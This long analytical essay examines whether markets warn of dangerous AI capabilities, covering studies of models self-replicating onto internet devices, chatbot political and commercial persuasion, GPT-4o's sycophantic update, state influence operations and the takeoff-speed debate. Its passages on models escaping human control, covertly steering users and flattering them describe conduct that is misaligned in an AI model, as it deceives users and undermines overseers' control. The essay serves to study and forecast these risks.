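The newest results come from *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published in October. Zhou and Freeman tested whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a free model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, completed the whole sequence, as did stronger models. Deccan Chronicle's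 *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers left out some security measures, so real devices could be harder to take over.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their usual rate. Anthropic also said it knew of no self-replicating AI program fully out of human control, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

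These results make two of the obstacles in RepliBench look less important. Nobody has to steal the weights of a free model, and a model that spreads through other people's devices doesn't need to pass an identity check to rent a computer. It still has to break into those devices, which was the least reliable of the three steps in the June study, but models' hacking skill has improved quickly along with their coding.

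### Criminal demand

Palisade's paper distinguishes two dangers. People might deliberately release a self-replicating agent, or an agent might copy itself on its own initiative. Only the first involves demand in the usual sense, and computer worms give some idea of how strong that demand might be.

Someone with enough skill and curiosity can build a self-spreading program without expecting to earn anything from it. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first worms to spread widely, and he had no customer for it. It copied itself to several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. He later said he had meant it to do no damage, but a design mistake made it slow many of those computers to a halt.

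GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, as models for the harm AI might help attackers do. WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded a ransom of at least $300 for each. It disrupted British hospitals, and some analysts put the damage in the billions of dollars, but its makers collected only about $140,000. NotPetya also displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid couldn't get their files back. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

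The WannaCry and NotPetya worms would not look important in a forecast based on criminal revenue. WannaCry brought in less than many ordinary frauds, and NotPetya's makers apparently wanted to cause damage. A worm that spreads widely also attracts attention, which most criminals want to avoid.

Criminals can earn more from infected devices by keeping control of them and renting them out. Kimwolf, a network of such devices, mostly cheap television boxes, had more than two million at its peak, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). This suggests there is a criminal market for software that spreads to other people's devices and stays there, but it doesn't show that the software needs to contain an AI model.

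A self-replicating model could work out how to run on an unfamiliar device, which an ordinary worm can't do unless its author planned for it. A criminal who uses a company's model over the internet can also lose access when the company notices, and running the model on the infected devices avoids this. But Zhou and Freeman expect that such a replicator might take days to double in number. Security experts told Live Science that leading models are too large to move around a monitored network without creating suspicious traffic. They thought criminals were more likely to use agents to speed up existing kinds of attack.

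A self-replicating agent might also earn money to pay for its own computers. In November 2024 METR concluded that there seemed to be no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying to thousands or millions of human-equivalents. METR estimated, in a passage quoted by Longterm Wiki, that agents with 5% of the market for business email scams, in which fraudsters trick companies into sending them money, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But to take that share, the agents would have to compete with human criminals who have the same models, and banks and police would respond as losses grew.

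For forecasting, the low cost of starting matters more than the size of this market. A criminal group couldn't afford to train a leading model, but it can download a free one, as can a curious student. Even weak demand could therefore be enough for someone to develop self-replicating AI, so forecasters need to estimate how many people could do so as well as how much they would earn.

### Self-replication in company safety policies

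The leading AI companies' first safety policies featured self-replication prominently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, treated early signs of it as a reason to move a model to stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, assigned its highest risk level, "critical", to a model that could survive and copy itself in the real world with minimal human instruction. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a warning level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

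All three companies later gave self-replication less weight. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold with a checkpoint for general autonomy. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing but not automatically to stricter safeguards. Google DeepMind left the autonomy level out of the February 2025 version of its policy. In April 2025, OpenAI moved self-replication to a group of research categories, which it studies without setting the thresholds and safeguards that apply to its main categories. Live in the Future, a technology website, reports that Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of its policy.

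All three companies kept or added thresholds for automated AI research. They are building that capability for their own use, so they had good reason to expect it soon. They may also have assumed that any model able to replicate against real defences would first reach a threshold for research or hacking.

The October results cast doubt on that assumption for small models. A model with 30 billion parameters is far from able to automate a leading company's research, but it may soon be able to copy itself between poorly protected devices. Companies might not detect this even if their policies still tracked self-replication, because each policy covers only that company's own models. Government testers such as AISI can examine free models from any developer, as Anthropic's researchers did for this study.

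### Whether safety should depend on models being unable to replicate

Narayanan thinks the debate pays too much attention to whether models can replicate. In his conversation with Cotra, he said that people should assume every model is capable of escaping and reproducing, and that "safety shouldn't rely on that being difficult." He called this partly a conservative assumption, but his main concern was that a world that depends on preventing replication will have no practice at dealing with it. If weak models spread first, people can strengthen their defences as the models improve, but they will have to learn much faster if the first model to spread is very capable.

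In response to this argument, Cotra questioned whether defenders would keep their advantage as AI improves, especially if powerful systems that don't share human goals cooperate with one another against human control. Cotra also questioned whether a clear warning would come in time to act on it. Narayanan agreed that he was assuming both, and said that if no warning came, it would most likely be because researchers had not measured enough of the right things.

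Narayanan's view still leaves evaluators with much to do, because defenders who assume that replication will happen need to know how fast copies spread and which protections stop them. A replicator that doubled every three days would go from one copy to about 1,000 in a month if nobody interfered. If defenders removed half of the copies every three days, the number would stay roughly constant, and faster removal would reduce it. Existing tests measure how often a model succeeds in copying itself, but not how quickly people with ordinary security tools can find the copies.

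Developments since that conversation support Narayanan on one point. In 2025 a developer could argue that a model was safe partly because it failed RepliBench. That argument is much weaker now that a free model can complete the whole sequence, if only in simplified tests. Anthropic's advice has moved in the same direction. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company advising people to make systems harder for replicators to enter, but also to prepare for a world where "they are here to stay".

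Cotra's worry applies mainly to models much more capable than those now close to replicating. A small model that spreads through television boxes would be a nuisance, and defenders might learn a good deal from it. But a far more capable model could later exploit the same weakness to run on those boxes. Manufacturers of cheap devices have little commercial reason to fix it, since customers rarely choose a television box for its security.

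## Persuasion

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. Businesses and political parties have long paid for it. It is a dangerous capability because a fraudster, a hostile government or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes could use the same skill. Unlike self-replication, which has almost no lawful customers of its own, persuasion has a very large lawful market. A harmful buyer may want much the same conversation as a lawful one, but they differ in the result they want and in how easily they can tell whether they got it.

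| Buyer | Wanted result | How the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers and sales teams | People buy something | Clicks and sales, within days |
| Chatbot companies | Users like the answers and come back | Ratings and usage, almost at once |
| Political campaigns and state operators | People change their opinions or votes | Surveys and elections, slowly and imprecisely |

Developers train models most readily for results that are valuable and easy to score. Chatbot companies' own desire for returning users will therefore probably affect models first, and the aims of state operators last.

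### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of the question is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The 707 issues were balanced between left and right. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to the model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and gave it one of eight persuasion strategies at random. They compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

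The average effect was 9.4 points. Many people may each have moved a little, so this is not the percentage of people who changed sides. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message that GPT-4o wrote, and 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The study tested several ways to make a model more persuasive. One was targeted training with a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Another method trained the chatbot to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations.

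| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Change in the share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pre-training | +1.6 | Higher with size, if later training is the same |
| Reward model, on open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating successful conversations, on open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
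| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Making a model larger is an expensive way to make it more persuasive. If a leading training run costs $500 million, using ten times as much computing costs about $5 billion and adds 1.6 points. The researchers found no reliable benefit from size among commercial models, which also differ in their later training. The reward model, which chooses among a model's possible replies, learned from 56,283 conversations. These would cost about $135,000 at $2.39 each, roughly what researchers pay for a recruited participant and the computing. The reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small free model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

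The largest gain in the table came from OpenAI's ordinary updates to GPT-4o. The gain was probably a by-product of training the model to give answers that users preferred, since nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to make it better at politics. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points.

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, but they also made more mistakes. Each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation, of which almost 30% were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have increased the effect, since a model that the researchers told to invent facts made more of them but was no more persuasive. A buyer who wants to change opinions therefore has no particular reason to want false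 claims, but also has little reason to pay for fact-checking.

Asking a model for facts may not reliably make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction in the United States and found that it made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive and other companies' models only slightly more persuasive.

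Models have since become more persuasive than skilled people, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Speed explains much of this advantage, since the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

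Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### People persuaded per dollar

A buyer can compare these methods with advertising by working out

people persuaded per dollar = share of people persuaded / cost of reaching one person.

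*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated both parts. In its experiments, conversations with two Claude models were about as persuasive as real campaign videos. Each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by about 13 percentage points, and the effect was about 5 points a month later. These figures are shares of people, so they can be used in the formula.

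The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot about politics. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements and got 55 conversations. Offering each participant $1 lowered the cost per conversation, and recruiting through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, lowered it further. For comparison, they put the price of showing someone a YouTube advertisement at 5 cents.

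| Method | Cost of reaching one person | People persuaded per $1,000, as published | If every method keeps 14% of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 10 | 140 |
| Chatbot, advertised on social media | $3.68 | 14 | 1.9 |
| Chatbot, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 19 | 2.7 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 21 | 2.9 |

The published figures, which make chatbots look cheaper than advertisements, reduce only the advertisement's measured effect. People watch an advertisement less carefully at home than in a paid survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of its effect would remain. The median estimate was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. They assumed the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect, and they list both choices among the study's limitations.

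The last column gives every method the median answer instead. This probably underestimates chatbots, because people have to pay some attention to type replies. But even if a conversation kept its full effect, an advertisement that kept 14% would persuade seven to ten times as many people per dollar. Chatbots would persuade more people per dollar only if advertisements kept less than about 2%. Better models narrow the gap but don't close it. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer models were 1.5 times as persuasive as a campaign advertisement on immigration and 2.3 times as persuasive on the minimum wage.

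Nearly all of the chatbot's cost was for finding people to talk to, since running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation. A company whose users already talk to its chatbot would pay only the 5 cents. With a 5-point effect, it could persuade about 1,000 people for $1,000, far more than any method in the table. Companies that already run popular chatbots may therefore be able to persuade people most cheaply.

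### Selling through a chatbot

Advertisers want people to act, and the best methods for changing opinions are not always the best for getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had disagreed, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised. Training a model to win arguments would therefore not necessarily make it good at selling.

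*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides more direct evidence about selling. In the study, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored".

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
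| First among a chatbot's suggestions, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The chatbot format made little difference until the researchers told the model to persuade. Labels didn't help significantly, and without them, fewer than a quarter of the people the chatbots tried to persuade noticed any bias. But the stakes were low, since only about a third of participants valued their book enough to turn down $1 for it. People might resist more when choosing a car or a mortgage.

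OpenAI sells something milder. It chooses advertisements separately from the system that writes ChatGPT's answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model reads the conversation to work out what the user wants, but uses this to select an advertisement and doesn't argue for the product. This arrangement is closer to the second row of the table than to the third.

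ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts its revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion on 31 August, less than 200 days after launch, from tens of thousands of advertisers. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this is less than $1 per user per year. Advertisers also seem unsure of the ads' value. *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of a thousand views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks, though this could also mean that OpenAI had more space to sell. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) mentions advertising agencies that had complained of poor results.

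An advertiser disappointed by placement would presumably pay more for persuasion. In the e-book experiment, making the chatbot more persuasive took only a different instruction, so the build lag for this capability is over. The remaining barrier is the companies' own policy, and perhaps their fear of losing users' trust. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot. A subscription business might find that drop unacceptable, but a company that depends on advertising might tolerate it.

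### Flattery in GPT-4o

Chatbot companies also want users to like the answers and return, and in April 2025 this demand changed a model in a way OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update released on 24 and 25 April made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

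OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer to a user's business plan scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.72. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.72, and training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main score that had limited flattery, and that the approval data probably contributed.

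OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automatic tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead because users had responded well. By 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

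A public outcry helped to reverse the change within days, which could reassure a forecaster. But users had also rewarded the behaviour when they rated answers one at a time. People may like each flattering reply and still dislike a chatbot that flatters everyone. A milder version might have pleased users in the trial without provoking complaints, and the company would have had no commercial reason to remove it.

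In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce obvious flattery, but a user who depends emotionally on a chatbot may also report long-term satisfaction. Approval data cost almost nothing to collect, so companies will probably keep training on them in some form.

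### Influence operations

Governments have long paid for covert propaganda, but demand alone may not lead state operators to use the most persuasive AI available. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT, and neither relied mainly on AI to change people's minds.

The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It hired local researchers who apparently did not know who employed them. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they, rather than an AI model, seem to have produced much of the centre's published work. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5, the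 first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to real news outlets under fake journalists' names. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that nearly 100 were published. The operators also posted many AI-written comments on social media, but these attracted little attention. Both campaigns got their best results by using audiences that others had already built, which fits the evidence that reaching people is the expensive part of persuasion.

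The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the claims of success came from the operators themselves. An official in Moscow can't easily measure opinion in Bolivia, so an operator may earn more by writing an impressive report than by persuading anybody. An advertiser, by contrast, can see whether sales rise. This may be one reason state spending has produced so little AI persuasion.

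State operators may not stay slow. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. In most cases it did not see the Russian operators making campaign material, but they could have made some of it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) found that operators sometimes use different companies' models for different parts of their work. The evidence also excludes campaigns that nobody detected. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert operations have begun using AI to hold text conversations with the public, the format that works best in experiments.

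Operators can also buy persuasion services from firms with lawful customers. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign aimed at Africa and Britain that looked like the work of a marketing company. If marketing firms develop persuasive chatbots for shops, a government could buy the service without paying to develop it.

### Persuasion in OpenAI's safety framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, along with hacking, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion, but Chen and colleagues criticise the method because it had people judge how persuasive the text seemed, without measuring whether it changed anyone's mind. Earlier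 research has found that perceived and actual persuasiveness are rarely correlated.

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The new version covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its criteria, and that it would instead rely on rules against using its products for political manipulation, investigations of misuse, and further research.

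The experiments partly support OpenAI's decision. Even the most persuasive combination of methods moved people by only about 16 points on average, far from convincing almost anyone of anything, and most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within months. Harm from persuasion would also probably build gradually, giving governments and companies more time to respond than they would have after the release of a pathogen. Limiting OpenAI's own models also would not prevent anyone from spending $135,000 to improve a free model.

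However, a definition based on deaths and dollars leaves out the harm people worry about most, which is swaying elections. Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by about 29,000 votes. At the published $48–74 per vote, winning that many votes would cost about $1.4–2.1 million, although the estimate is optimistic and the other party could spend money too. Models have also become more persuasive than human experts since OpenAI made its decision. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a warning level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

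The flattering version of GPT-4o came out ten days after the change, but the old framework probably would not have stopped it. Its tests measured whether a model could write persuasive text on request, whereas GPT-4o flattered users without being asked. OpenAI says the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. It has since promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users like the new model. Keeping that promise will sometimes mean rejecting an update that would have brought more people back to ChatGPT.

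## Whether the market gives warning before danger

The public noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because so many people were using the model. Some researchers think dangerous capabilities will also become visible early, because companies will sell weak versions before anyone can build strong ones. If they are right, sales data could provide early warning of those capabilities.

### Christiano's argument

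Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known argument of this kind in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. Three years later Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through it in a long online exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects dangerous AI to arrive with much less notice. The essay's argument has four steps:

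1. Before anyone can build an extremely capable AI system, somebody can build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse system would be almost as useful.
3. Investors can see how much it would earn, so many well-funded companies try to build it.
4. One of them therefore builds and sells it first, and it changes the economy before the better system exists.

An obvious objection to the claim about usefulness is that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have achieved almost nothing that people have. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful in science or industry, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage.

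The essay uses a hypothetical example to explain why investors would act early. If somebody could raise $10 billion today to build a system that could take over the world, then six months ago it would almost certainly have been worth raising $5 billion for a system that could only transform the world, because the investors would have had six months of enormous profits.

Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, but it would be hard to miss, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3–4% he gave as the current rate in 2021. He put the chance of a faster takeoff at about 30%.

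Christiano's reasoning about AI in general also applies to a single dangerous capability. If a system that breaks into networks as well as an expert is worth $50 million to companies that test their own defences, one that does it as well as a beginner might be worth $5 million. We should therefore expect someone to be selling the beginner-level system before anyone has built the expert-level one.

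### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions of a dangerous AI will exist but doubts they will matter much. He points out that no company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, and that no digital currency with most of Bitcoin's design handled a tenth as many payments a year earlier.

His clearest example is a nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom causes a certain average number of others to split. Suppose a million atoms split at the start. After 10,000 rounds, only about 45 atoms are splitting if the average is 0.999, but about 22 billion are if it is 1.001. An engineer who had reached 0.999 would therefore get almost no power from the reactor, despite having nearly all the technology needed.

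Yudkowsky also thinks investors often miss valuable opportunities. Technology companies were spending billions on software in 2015, but no other medium-sized team with comparable computing power was trying to build anything like AlphaGo, the program Google's DeepMind used to beat the best human players of the board game Go. Somebody could similarly spend $1 billion on the right approach to powerful AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

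In a further discussion with Christiano and Cotra a week later, Yudkowsky argued that even financial markets react late. He had read about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, several weeks before prices fell sharply, and he thought investors had also been slow to respond to Covid and to problems with American mortgages. Christiano noted that the wider market had fallen only 1.5% in the last few days, after a 2.5% decline over the previous two weeks. The mortgage crisis is a better example than Evergrande, because banks that had strong reason to examine the loans lost huge sums on them.

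Christiano agreed that AlphaGo and its successors were a big jump. He estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's later system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years' progress at the earlier rate, made in about five. But he thought that such jumps happen mostly when a large laboratory enters a field where only a few programmers had been working, and that once many companies are spending heavily, they have already found the easy improvements. He considered nuclear weapons the closest to an exception among important technologies.

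If Christiano is right about crowded fields, sales should give more warning of some dangerous capabilities than others. Dozens of companies compete to sell coding tools and autonomous agents, so a large unannounced jump in either would be surprising. Nobody competes to sell self-replication, and although a forecaster can watch sales of the lawful skills it requires, such as cloud administration, those sales won't show when a model can combine those skills to replicate itself.

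Legal delays can also make sales a late sign of dangerous capabilities. Yudkowsky observed that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the wait was for permission to sell it. An AI that designed vaccines in an hour would therefore hardly change the industry's sales, but a criminal using the same skill to design a pathogen would not wait for permission.

### What has happened since the debate

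In 2021 the two men disagreed about Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote code. Christiano guessed that its value might start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would give at most about $160 million by 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Code alone was selling at a rate of $1 billion a year, about six months after its general release. Customers were paying a great deal for AI coding before AI hacking caused alarm in April 2026, as one would expect from Christiano's argument. But sales grew much faster than he had guessed, so the warning was shorter.

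Yudkowsky and Christiano also gave odds on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at about 8%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. This is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because an event that one theory makes twice as likely as another only doubles the odds in favour of the first. Few customers pay for olympiad mathematics, so Christiano's argument did not imply that there would be much commercial warning of it.

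### Steady progress and sudden usefulness

Even if a technology improves steadily, its usefulness can change suddenly. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, writes that engines improved for two centuries while people kept using horses, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

Steam engines improved steadily, turning 0.5% of their fuel's energy into work in about 1750, 2% in 1800, 10% in 1850 and 20% in 1900 (DeLong, 2026, *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*). But farm horses remained common well into the twentieth century, and petrol and diesel tractors, not steam engines, eventually replaced most of them.

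*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) explains part of the delay. Early tractors could plough a field but could not weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one might still need horses. In 1924 the Farmall became the first tractor that could do both. General-purpose tractors like it made up 38% of sales in 1935 and 85% in 1940.

But the horses disappeared more gradually than Jones suggests. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives the official counts for American farms.

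| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Average fall per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 3% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 6% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 10% |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number fell by 59%, not 90%. The decline accelerated, but it took nearly 40 years, and anyone watching tractor sales could have foreseen it. Henry Ford's company was mass-producing tractors by 1917, seven years before the Farmall. Steam engines sold even when they were very poor, mainly to coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Both cases support Christiano, since the weak version found a niche.

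Horses disappeared faster from cities than from farms. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of horses kept off farms fell 82%, from 2.13 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925. If the two estimates are comparable, horses were replaced much faster where they mostly pulled loads along roads, which a lorry could do on its own.

Usefulness, like complete exploits, can arrive late because one mistake can ruin a job with many steps. Suppose an AI agent must get ten steps right in a row. If it gets each step right with probability r, it completes the job with probability r¹⁰. Suppose also that a finished job is worth $100 to the customer and each attempt costs $30, including checking time.

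| Reliability per step | Jobs completed | Average gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | −$27 |
| 80% | 11% | −$19 |
| 90% | 35% | $5 |
| 95% | 60% | $30 |
| 98% | 82% | $52 |

Nobody would pay for the agent until it was about 89% reliable per step. A forecaster who looked only at sales would miss the steady improvement that tests of single steps would show long before then.

The length of the warning then depends on how fast the error rate falls. Going from 89% to 98% reliability means cutting errors from about 11% to 2%, or halving them 2.5 times. If errors halve every year, customers start buying two and a half years before the agent reaches 98%, compared with only ten months if errors halve every four months.

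The same agent could be useful to a criminal before it had any lawful customers. If the criminal doesn't check the work, each attempt costs $5 and each success brings in $100, attempts pay off once one in 20 succeeds, which requires a reliability of about 74% per step. If errors halve every year, the agent reaches that reliability about 14 months before the first lawful customer would buy it. Criminals may earn less than $100 from each success, and failed attempts can lead to arrest. But lawful sales still give poor warning of any crime in which failure brings little expense or risk.

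Developers can often sell an unreliable system earlier by having people do the steps it does badly. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an agent gets eight of them right 98% of the time but the other two only 60% of the time. Alone, it completes 31% of jobs. If a person takes over the two hard steps, the success rate rises to 85%. Farmers did something similar when they ploughed with a tractor and weeded with horses, and early coding assistants suggested lines for a programmer to correct.

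Yudkowsky's example of a nearly finished product with almost no value was a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations. He added that it would be valuable in a new city built around such cars, but that governments make it too hard to build such a city. By the time of the debate, Google's sister company Waymo had been selling driverless rides for almost a year in part of the Phoenix area, where the roads are wide and the weather is usually clear. The rides brought in little compared with what the company had spent, but they showed outsiders that the technology worked.

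A gradual warning may still leave little time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Systems well beyond human ability would follow within another year. The post compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerously steep.

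### Capabilities that exist before anyone can buy them

Christiano's argument also assumes that a company sells a valuable system soon after building it. Yudkowsky suggested in 2021 that developers might hide an early ability to avoid unwelcome attention. Anthropic had a different reason to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, since customers might have used it to attack other people's software.

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. Customers could buy that model, but at about the same time Anthropic's staff began testing Mythos Preview, which was far better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find ways to take control of software remotely, left it running overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit.

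In April Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model so that they could start fixing important software before similar models became widely available. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with extra safeguards. A forecaster who watched only what ordinary customers could buy would have learned of the new ability about three months after Anthropic did.

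The market had given a partial warning. Customers could already use Opus 4.6 to find software flaws, so forecasters should have expected AI to get better at hacking eventually. But Opus 4.6 almost never produced a working exploit, so forecasters could not tell from its sales how soon that would change. The public learned of the jump in ability because Anthropic chose to announce it.

A company may also keep a model to itself without announcing it. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's recent acceleration becomes clear only when you count its unreleased models, so public models may give a poor idea of what a company has.

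METR found that the time horizons of public models double every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a company's internal models were six months ahead of the best public ones, their horizon would be about 3.2 times as long, or roughly 86 hours instead of 27. A hidden lead of a year would make it about ten times as long.

Outsiders can't tell from sales data how far a company's withheld model is ahead of the ones it sells. The company can keep earning more from older models as new customers arrive and prices fall. When its staff use the withheld model for research, that use doesn't appear in sales data. The company's spending on computing might rise, but outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the computers were serving customers, training a new model or running the withheld one.

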